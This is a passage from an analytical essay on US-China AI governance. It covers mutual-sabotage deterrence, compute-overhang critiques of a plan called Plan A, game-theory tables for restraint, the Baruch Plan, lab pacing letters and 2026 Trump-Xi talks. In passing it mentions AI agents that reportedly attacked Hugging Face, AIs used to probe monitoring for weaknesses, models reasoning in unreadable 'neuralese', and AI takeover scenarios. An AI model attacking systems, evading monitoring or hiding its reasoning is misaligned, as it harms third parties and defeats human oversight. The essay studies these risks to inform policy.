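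Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. A country with a good missile shield might have been tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep AI projects open to sabotage. They also want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, develop cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and put large data centres far from cities.

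They scorn voluntary moratoria. Armed forces want many of the dangerous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and if nobody can verify compliance, each side will assume the other is cheating. Plan A largely agrees, so it calls for inspection backed by a threat. Hendrycks complained under Plan A's announcement that it had used his idea without citing it, and he received an apology and the promise of a footnote.

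Under MAIM, a government that ruins one foreign training run with a cyberattack loses little, at least if the rival does not escalate, so the threat is fairly easy to believe. Under Plan A, a government that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. MAIM would at best produce a series of short delays, though, because the victim of a cyberattack can repair the damage and try again within weeks or months.

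MAIM also depends on each government judging correctly when a rival's project has become a bid for dominance. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* dismisses MAIM as unrealistic and warns that the AI race gives countries a growing incentive to strike a competitor's AI infrastructure first. It proposes making that infrastructure harder to attack. This would reduce the temptation to strike, but it would also weaken the mutual vulnerability that both MAIM and Plan A rely on.

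### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, warned about the danger of stored-up computing power in comments on a draft of Plan A. He set it out in full in July 2026 in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He imagines a city that has stopped a fire outside its gates and builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster. In Plan A, the tinder is mostly chips. AI researchers call such a store of unused capability an overhang.

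Plan A has the world's computing power growing about fivefold a year for four years from 2030, and then by about 60% a year. That makes it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. Software progress is meanwhile held back. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion s times faster. After k tenfold increases, an explosion that would have taken a time T takes:

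T / s^k

Davidson says the AI Futures Project estimates that s is about 5. Kokotajlo guessed about 3 in the Lawfare interview. The table applies both values to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power | Duration if s = 5 | Duration if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4½ days |

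Kokotajlo's lower figure matters in 2033, when six weeks might give governments time to meet and respond, but it makes little difference by 2040.

The most extreme figures are probably too short, because research needs more than computing power. Some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has. If a tenth of the original year was unavoidable waiting, the explosion would still take about 37 days in 2040, even with s at 5. But an explosion in 2040 would also start from more capable AI. In the AI Futures Project's forecast of an unrestrained race, AI goes from the level of top human experts to superintelligence in about two months, and under Plan A, AI would already have reached expert level in the mid-2030s.

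The overhang includes training methods as well as chips. The participating governments would forbid the use of any published methods they thought too dangerous, and a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge for a very fast explosion would also rise throughout the decade.

Davidson thinks this harms Plan A in two ways. First, it makes the deal less stable. One secret project might reach superintelligence within a week and then dominate everyone else, and each government may be tempted to go first in case another does. Second, if the deal breaks down openly, the race that follows is more dangerous than the one the deal prevented.

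How much this matters depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is without a deal. If someone already expects extinction with 99% probability, a faster explosion can raise that by at most one percentage point. It could add up to 90 points for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a chip shortage to prevent an explosion altogether. This is politically awkward for Plan A, because the people its supporters most need to persuade are those with moderate fears, who have the most reason to fear the overhang.

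### Would anyone pull the switch?

Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to remove these dangers, so Davidson's case depends on whether it would work.

Davidson first doubts that anyone would detect a violation quickly enough. If an explosion lasts two weeks, a delay of a few days uses up much of the time available to stop it. A careful cheater would tamper with the inspectors' equipment, start in secret, and keep copying its best models and discoveries to safe places, so it would have a head start even after losing its data centres. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests building all AIs to refuse such work, but admits that this is tricky, because people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

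Even a quick alarm might not settle whether a violation has happened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from an unmistakable signal. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect incoming missiles, and both sides know it. With AI, the nearest equivalent might be a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who reach a consensus that a violation has happened or might have happened.

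Davidson also doubts whether a government could destroy the data centres in time. The cheater could disable the kill switches in advance, disrupt the other side's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its sites. A treaty might therefore have to ban American forces from going near America's own data centres. More participants would make the problem harder. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach, and China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

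Davidson worries most about whether a government would go through with it. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. Plan A needs countries to act despite the threat of retaliation. If the United States breaks the deal, China is supposed to destroy the American data centres, but it knows that the United States would destroy the Chinese ones in return. That fear would discourage China from enforcing the deal.

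In simple terms, China gains from destruction only if:

(q₁ − q₂) × L > c

Here q₁ is the chance of disaster if China lets the American project continue, q₂ is the chance that remains after both sides lose their data centres, L is how bad the disaster would be, and c is the certain cost of losing the data centres. The cheater can raise q₂ by copying its models elsewhere beforehand, and c increases every year as the economy depends more on the new chips. Going back to the computing power of 2030 would mean losing 99% of the world's total in 2033 and 99.99% in 2040, and even Buterin's emergency brake would be temporary.

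Destroying a country's chips may not be enough, because with intact chip factories it could quickly replace its data centres, and with billions of robots it could quickly replace the factories. Plan A would therefore keep factories and robots in special zones that the rival could also destroy, so enforcing the deal could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far more pressure against a decision like this.

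China's position looks even worse under his figures for who owns the chips. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%. Compute destruction would spare the chips each country had at the start, so if China used it to punish American cheating, China would go from having a little over half of America's computing power back to a tenth.

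On the same figures, the United States might improve its relative position by destroying everything even if China had done nothing wrong. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggests the reverse: China's economy depends less on AI chips, and China triggers the destruction to get ahead. Nobody can know in 2026 which country would have more to gain in 2040, but either could use the switch for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. An unstable leader might also use it on impulse.

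Kokotajlo's account of the device partly answers this. He expects governments to use it only when relations have collapsed and people fear that the other side will build superintelligence and attack. Both sides have openly stopped complying by then, so nobody needs to detect anything and q₁ is high. Davidson's doubts are much stronger when one side is cheating in secret and the evidence is ambiguous. The AI Futures Project considers open collapse the greater danger, so a device that works only in that case would still be valuable. Deterrence also doesn't require certainty, since a government might not cheat if it saw even a one-in-five chance of losing most of its economy.

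But this defence relies on leaders being frightened enough at the right moment. After several quiet years under the deal, a new president may think the danger exaggerated. As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but it would also remove the person who can refuse, as Arkhipov did on B-59, and let sensors that can raise false alarms trigger the most destructive action in the scheme. This seems a serious drawback in a plan meant to keep decisions in human hands and open to correction.

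### Holding back hardware first

Davidson thinks the world could avoid most of the stored-up capability by reversing Plan A's approach. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal failed, the race would resume with roughly the chips that existed when the deal began.

He sees two main drawbacks. Adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software, because developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read and check. Better software may lead to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to learn to align such systems unless they ban them permanently.

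The other drawback is that methods leak, since a secret project can steal an algorithm much more easily than a hundred thousand chips. Better security would help, and developers could favour methods that work only at a very large scale or run badly on the kinds of chip that secret projects own.

Plan A relies on chips for growth partly because of leakage. The AI Futures Project still accepts some software progress, because it doubts that anyone could solve alignment without that progress.

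Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, and suspects that the people who wrote Plan A are too. He therefore favours starting with software, because that keeps more options open. Over time, governments will learn whether they can reliably verify and destroy data centres, and whether they can eliminate secret projects. If they start with software and it goes badly, they can build more chips, though this takes a while. If they start with chips and find that the kill switches don't work, they have to demolish enormously valuable data centres and factories, which hardly anyone will want to do.

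This argument applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about logging a forest to data centres. It is persuasive about chips, but it overlooks that an efficient way of training AI can't be unlearned once it is known, whereas a government can destroy a data centre. Even the slow progress that Davidson wants would use up some of the time in which inspectors can still find a dangerous project.

A commenter under the Forethought essay adds that software is less predictable. Somebody might discover a method that learns from far fewer examples, and AI would then advance suddenly on existing chips. Governments would also have to agree on which lines of research to allow, whereas they can count chips. The commenter thinks good enough verification would solve most of Davidson's problems with Plan A, and asks whether governments should slow chip production as well.

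The argument from option value seems to favour holding back both at first, as the MIRI draft would. Governments can relax either restriction later, but they cannot recall a published method and would find it very painful to give up the chips. However, alignment researchers would have to manage without the more capable AI that Plan A would give them.

One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes going further. The United States, its allies and China would destroy much of the existing stock of chips, along with the factories and machines that make the most advanced ones, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. He guesses that a country leaving the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and catch up, giving everyone else time to revive the pause. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a hidden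 project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could give its owner a decisive advantage if the world had given them up.

The proposal would dismantle the industry so that the pause is hard to reverse. A treaty that countries can end quickly gives little protection, but one that takes 20 years to undo also binds people who never agreed to it. Plan A avoids this by letting the economy grow, though whatever is built during that growth is also hard to remove.

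Destroying the chips would not fully restore the earlier balance either, because nobody could take back what China had learned about American methods, and China would probably have caught up in chip technology as well. Davidson thinks this could leave China dominant after a failed deal, perhaps under a single global dictator. He still believes that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of this outcome. Kokotajlo sees the spread of knowledge as a benefit, because without it power over AI would concentrate in one country.

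Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. Governments would have to find out whether they are reliable while the chips were accumulating. At the planned rate, the world's computing power would grow tenfold in about 17 months, so the stock would soon become painful to give up. Governments could hold back new chips until the kill switches and inspections passed further tests. But they would still add chips after each success, and a later government would find the larger stock harder to destroy if the tests turned out to be wrong.

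## Why rivals would agree, and what has stopped them so far

All of these arrangements require the American and Chinese governments to want a deal at the same time. By early December 2026 they had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and reached an understanding about weapons, but had not agreed to limit what anyone may build. Simple game theory can explain when two rivals would both want such a limit, and the events of 1946 and 2026 give some idea of how far to trust that explanation.

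### When restraint pays

Suppose two rival countries can each either restrain their AI developers or let them race. As an illustrative scoring, a country gets 100 if it reaches superintelligence first, 20 if its rival does, and 0 if the race ends in a catastrophe that hits both. If both restrain, each scores 54. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each would average 60 with no risk of catastrophe, and less as that risk rises. The example assumes the risk is the same whether one country races or both do.

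With a 30% risk of catastrophe, the scores are:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 54, China 54 | US 14, China 70 |
| **US races** | US 70, China 14 | US 42, China 42 |

These numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (70 against 54) or races (42 against 14). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 42, although each would get 54 if both held back.

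The dilemma exists only in the middle of the range of risk:

| Risk of catastrophe | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | What each country wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 95 | 19 | 57 | No deal |
| 30% | 54 | 70 | 14 | 42 | A deal, and to cheat on it |
| 60% | 54 | 40 | 8 | 24 | A deal, and to keep it if the other does |

On these scores, neither country wants a deal if the risk is below 10%. Above 46%, neither would cheat if it trusted the other to keep the deal, because even winning alone is too dangerous. Even at a 60% risk, a country should still restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than about 53% likely to do the same.

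Inspection matters most when the risk is moderate. Suppose both countries return to the race if inspectors catch one of them cheating in time. At a 30% risk, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 57%. If sanctions also take 10 points from the cheater, a 42% chance is enough. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, proposes the same combination of detection and penalties. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying becomes the rational choice.

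The two countries also have to rate the risk about equally. If Washington puts it at 60% and Beijing puts it at 5%, China prefers an open race (57) to a deal that both sides keep (54). Better inspection would not change that preference. The United States would have to persuade China that the danger is real, or pay it to sign.

### Being ahead, and believing it

The tables assume that both countries are equally likely to win the race. If the United States instead has an 80% chance of winning, then at a 30% risk an open race is worth about 59 to it and 25 to China. The United States would then prefer racing to an equal deal worth 54 to each country, unless it put the risk above 36%. But restraint is still worth 108 to the two countries combined, compared with 84 for racing, so an unequal deal could leave both better off. Being ahead therefore affects the terms a country can demand more than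 whether a deal is possible, at least if the countries can divide the benefits through things like chips and access to markets.

A false belief about who is ahead does more harm. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each wants at least 59 points, and together they want more than the 108 available. The political scientist James Fearon made the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting. They fail to reach it because they have private information about their strength and reasons to bluff, because they cannot commit to keeping it, or, less often, because the prize cannot be divided. AI seems to present all three problems. Companies keep their best models to themselves, a government cannot bind its successors to stay behind in the race, and superintelligence may be a prize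 that only one side gets.

The evidence about who is ahead leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, Rhodium Group projects that the computing power installed in the United States will be six or seven times all the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027, unless policy changes substantially. Yet the AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead. American officials can therefore feel safe because of their lead in chips, while Chinese officials expect to catch up because the gap between the two countries' models is small.

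Chinese officials may also doubt that a deal would leave them safe. In a May 2026 Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

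### The Baruch Plan

The two superpowers had failed at a much more ambitious form of coordination long before that crisis. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had perhaps nine of them. A group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan to keep other countries from building their own. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous facility, starting with the uranium mines. It rejected relying on inspections of national plants, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or for bombs. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Plan A applies the same idea to AI chips, since a large cluster outside a licensed data centre would be suspicious in itself.

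President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control later. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the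 Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Baruch's plan required the weaker side to open its territory first and trust the stronger side to disarm later. Even if the Americans had kept their word, they would still have known how to make a bomb, while the Soviets would have promised not to learn. Gromyko's proposal was no better for the Americans, who would have given up their weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

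The two sides also disagreed sharply about who was ahead and by how much. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 15 to 20 years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949. He therefore had much less reason to accept second place than the Americans supposed. Historians still argue about whether he would have accepted any version of the plan. A closed dictatorship had its own reasons to keep foreign inspectors out, and the quarrel over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Dean Acheson, the American diplomat whose name was on the original report, thought Baruch's proposed punishments were empty, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the voting rules were.

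Plan A avoids some of this, because its opening stop and rising ceiling would bind both countries equally. Its open research would also let the country that is behind catch up, which Baruch never offered. These terms make the plan easier for China to accept, but an American president would have more trouble winning support for it at home.

### Niebuhr on world government

After the Baruch Plan failed, many people concluded that the world needed a single government. Reinhold Niebuhr replied in *The Illusion of World Government* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949) that nobody, except perhaps a tyrant, can create a government by decree, and that a government has only limited power to turn its people into a community. People mostly obey laws because they already share some sense of justice and other ties. Police can deal with the few who disobey, but they cannot hold a society together on their own.

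Supporters of world government liked to cite the American Constitution. Niebuhr pointed out that its preamble speaks of forming a "more perfect" union, and that the thirteen states were already united, having fought a war together. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union had no such basis, and that the advocates were mistaking a desirable world order for an attainable one.

He also doubted that fear of atomic war could supply the missing bond. Fear of a common enemy has often brought peoples together, he observed, but he knew of no case in which peoples formed a community because they feared each other.

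An agreement on AI can avoid the first part of this argument by requiring less. Wagman does not expect Washington and Beijing to agree soon about privacy, censorship or military use, and thinks they need to agree only about catastrophe. Under her proposal, and at least the opening stage of Plan A, each country would keep its own government, courts and army, and would comply because it expected to lose by cheating. The nuclear powers have refrained from attacking each other for decades on roughly that basis, without becoming a community, though they came close to failing in the B-59 incident.

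Niebuhr's argument becomes stronger again as the agreement becomes more demanding. Two governments that jointly decide each year how capable AI may become need some shared idea of what is dangerous and what is fair. Mutual fear gives them a reason to stop but no basis for deciding when to start again. His remark about common enemies is more encouraging for supporters of a deal, because anyone who believes that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten both Americans and Chinese can say that the two countries have one. At present, however, each government worries at least as much about the other government.

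### The companies ask for a brake

The companies face a dilemma like that of the two countries, and in 2026 many of their employees said so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from late July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks for the option to slow down but does not ask anyone to do so yet. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

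John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is useful in the version of the table where the two sides are most afraid, because each wants to restrain itself but must first believe that the other does too. A thousand researchers who privately share a worry can't help either side form that belief until they publish it.

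OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. So a company will stop by itself, at least briefly, if the shock is large enough.

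On the weekend of 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies still had no common standard for what a "paced" company does. Such a standard could measure the capabilities of a company's models, or the share of its computing power that goes into new ones. The companies also needed someone to check compliance and a government willing to bind any company that refused. Leicht stresses that a single major developer outside the agreement could leave the risk almost as high as before.

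American competition law also makes an agreement harder. If rival firms promise each other to limit what they develop, a prosecutor can treat the promise as a cartel. An administration that wanted a slowdown could help them with an exemption or a law, but Donald Trump indicated that he was not interested. Leicht notes an argument that the president could even use antitrust provisions to stop the companies from coordinating. Nobody had settled the question by December. A company could avoid this legal risk by slowing down alone, but it could then lose business to its rivals.

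By November the agreement among the companies looked weaker than the September headlines had suggested. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes a fragile consensus that grows and shrinks by the week. Leicht says nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He still expects governments to try it soon, and fears they will adopt a badly designed version.

Amodei has become more specific about his terms. In November he was still calling a halt infeasible and undesirable. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause in frontier development if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against an American delay alone. This puts him in the middle row of the table, as a player who wants a deal but will not be the only one to keep it. Anthropic gives up nothing by taking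 this position for now, because the equipment to verify a selective freeze does not exist yet and neither government has offered one.

### What the leaders agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) wrote before their second meeting, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

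Trump and Xi met again at the White House on 24 September, less than two weeks after the company heads called for a slowdown. Xi wanted safeguards to keep AI under human control. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of the subject that morning, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He also claimed that China took the same position.

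That claim was wrong about safeguards but not about speed. When Amodei called for pacing, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks the position may well change if Chinese companies see more evidence of potential catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing's suspicion is easy to understand, because the leader in a race always gains something when everyone stops, and Amodei had also argued for keeping advanced chips away from China. Even Wagman, who takes the companies' fears seriously, thinks it was reasonable at first to ask whether those fears served a competitive interest.

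The September meeting produced two modest results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not limit it to systems beyond human ability. The White House did not say which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each side would have to disclose.

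In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter more than it sounds, because if Chinese and American testers see the same models misbehave, their governments' estimates of the risk may converge, and those estimates determine which row of the table they are in.

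The leaders met for the third time in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again called for human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This extends the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

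These agreements fit the top row of the table, where the risk looks small. Each requires little of either country and would be worth having even if both meant to race as hard as they could. So far, neither government has publicly behaved as if it wanted a limit on capability and lacked only a way to check the other. Many supporters of a pause treat verification as the main obstacle, and it would become one if the governments were frightened enough to want a limit. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still to settle.

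### Signs of a change of mind

Beijing's public language about AI became much more alarmed in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication.

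An essay is weak evidence of what a government would sign, because it is not binding and a country that is behind in AI has a reason to sound worried if it wants the leader to slow down. But the foreign ministry had called such worries fearmongering two months earlier, and the party's main journal does not usually print alarming things by accident. An offer to admit inspectors to a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence.

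American politics is also moving, though more in Congress than in the White House. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The Democrats then won the midterm elections on 3 November.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but it would do little about models used only internally. The SAFE AI Act, still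 a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing because the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

None of the three is law, and Trump could veto any of them. But a domestic law would make an American promise to China more believable, because a president who cannot order American companies to slow down cannot offer an American slowdown in exchange for a Chinese one.

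### Threatening China into a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, the same problem that sank the Baruch Plan. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China, and use that threat to bring about a deal that slows both countries.

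The table shows why this might work. If the race is even without throttling and the risk is 30%, an open race is worth 42 to China. If throttling gave the United States an 80% chance of winning, that value would fall to 25, and China would find many more deals attractive. The most obvious way to throttle China is to limit its computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rented foreign data centres, together with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve.

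Washington took a large step in that direction days before the Shenzhen meeting, when a new Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so Bessent was running the dialogue with China and helping to tighten the controls in the same month. Yet he insisted that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and nobody offered to relax the chip rules in return for a slower pace. The United States now has the leverage that Goldstein and Salib want, but is using it to stay ahead.

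The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat must include a promise, because "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes they won't be shot if they stop. The United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022 without offering to lift the restrictions if China slowed its AI development. If Chinese leaders think the controls will continue whatever they do, they have a strong reason to build their own chips and little reason to negotiate.

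China is already building its own AI supply chain, an effort that the Carnegie Endowment notes began long before the American controls. Bessent himself says that Chinese firms have ordered few H200s. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, reaches the opposite conclusion to Goldstein and Salib, and would keep selling chips to China so that it stays dependent. That dependence would strengthen a later threat to stop sales, but China would have more computing power in the meantime.

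Throttling also makes the United States less willing to agree. In the example, it raises the value of an open race for the Americans from 42 to 59, so they would refuse the equal deal they would have accepted before. A president with a twelvefold advantage in chips may prefer racing to making a deal.

Whether a deal made under pressure would last depends mainly on its terms. Suppose China, under the throttle, signs a deal worth 30 to it, more than the 25 it expects from a race. A few years later, its own chip factories have made the race even again. Leaving is now worth 42 to China, so it leaves. If the deal had been worth 45 to China, it would have stayed, and the Americans would still have gained by signing, getting 63 instead of 59. On these numbers, any deal worth between 42 and 49 to China would still hold after the change.

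Japan's experience with the Washington Naval Treaty shows the risk of the harsher version. In 1922 Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States were each allowed. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's telegrams and knew how far its negotiators would retreat, so the Americans held out for the lowest figure Japan would take. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio for years, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan's growing ambitions in China also contributed, but the ratio gave the treaty's opponents at home an easy argument.

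American leverage over AI may fade faster. Even if controls are strictly enforced, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have between five and seventeen times China's computing power in 2030, depending on how well China's chip industry does. At five times, the United States would be only a little better placed than under a softer policy, which would leave it with three times. An American government that wanted to follow Goldstein and Salib would do best to bargain while the gap is wide, and to offer terms that China would still accept after the gap had narrowed.

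## Who runs the arrangement and how it ends

Fair terms make a deal more likely to last, but a deal to limit AI can also last too long. It fails if it lapses before researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, because the race then resumes, probably with more chips and better methods. It also fails if it continues after the danger has passed, perhaps because the officials who run it have grown used to their powers. Any rule that makes the deal easier to end makes it less likely to become permanent but more likely to lapse too early.

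The default matters a lot if the United States and China disagree about whether to continue the arrangement. If it expires unless both renew it, either government can end it by doing nothing, but if it continues until both agree to end it, either can keep the whole world under it indefinitely.

### What has to happen before development resumes

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other countries. The Council would appoint, and could dismiss, a Director-General, who would serve for four years and lead a technical body that handles the detailed rules. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General could change the limits on computing power immediately, but the change would end after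 thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The agreement has no expiry date. The drafters suggest lifting the halt only after there is a record of success in alignment, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor, but the articles on revision and duration contain no test for lifting it. In practice, the halt would end when Washington and Beijing both decided to end it. They might do so for a bad reason, such as a recession, or one of them might refuse for another, such as wanting to keep the equality with its rival that the halt had given it.

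Other members could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Anything the Council's own members agreed on would take effect.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and declare that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that many arms treaties use. In that time it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still sabotage or attack any superintelligence project it started after leaving. The drafters found no close precedent for these terms in older treaties. The terms might well keep a small country in the agreement, but the United States and China seem unlikely to hand over their data centres in order to leave, and both sit on the Council that would supervise the surrender.

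Plan A comes closer to setting a deadline. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander wants governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two, before the deal collapses, a secret project catches up or cheaper technology makes inspections ineffective. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's argument that treaties cannot last forever, and that if the race is going to restart, it should restart early and in good conditions.

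Plan A puts its own chance of dissolving or badly decaying before 2040 at about even. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's more exact figure of roughly 48% within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is a little over 6% a year, and the deal would have a 27% chance of surviving 20 years and a 14% chance of surviving 30.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the deal fails at a steady yearly rate h, and researchers solve alignment at a steady yearly rate a. The chance that they finish before the deal fails is:

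a / (a + h)

If alignment takes ten years on average, researchers solve it before the deal fails about 60% of the time. If it takes 30 years on average, they do so about a third of the time. Halving the rate at which the deal fails raises those chances to about 75% and 50%. Plan A aims to speed up alignment by putting expert-level AI to work on it, while MIRI's draft aims to make the deal less likely to fail by making it painful to leave. Real treaties do not fail at a steady rate, though. A treaty may be safer once it has survived its first change of government, but it may weaken every year if it covers a fast-changing technology.

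Plan A's deadline is also not firm, because the pause lasts until somebody judges that alignment is solved. In the story that happens around 2040, and governments then give AI systems the final say over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Presidents and party leaders would go on making ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse if one of them attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason. Alexander argues that people are the ones who break deals, cheat and wage war, so trustworthy AI could end the risk of a lapse. But if the AI were wrongly judged trustworthy, it might be impossible to take those powers back. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

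### Two agreements that ended early

Recent history supports Plan A's pessimism about treaties. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes how the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, violated or left a wide range of arms control agreements over the past 20 years and let others expire.

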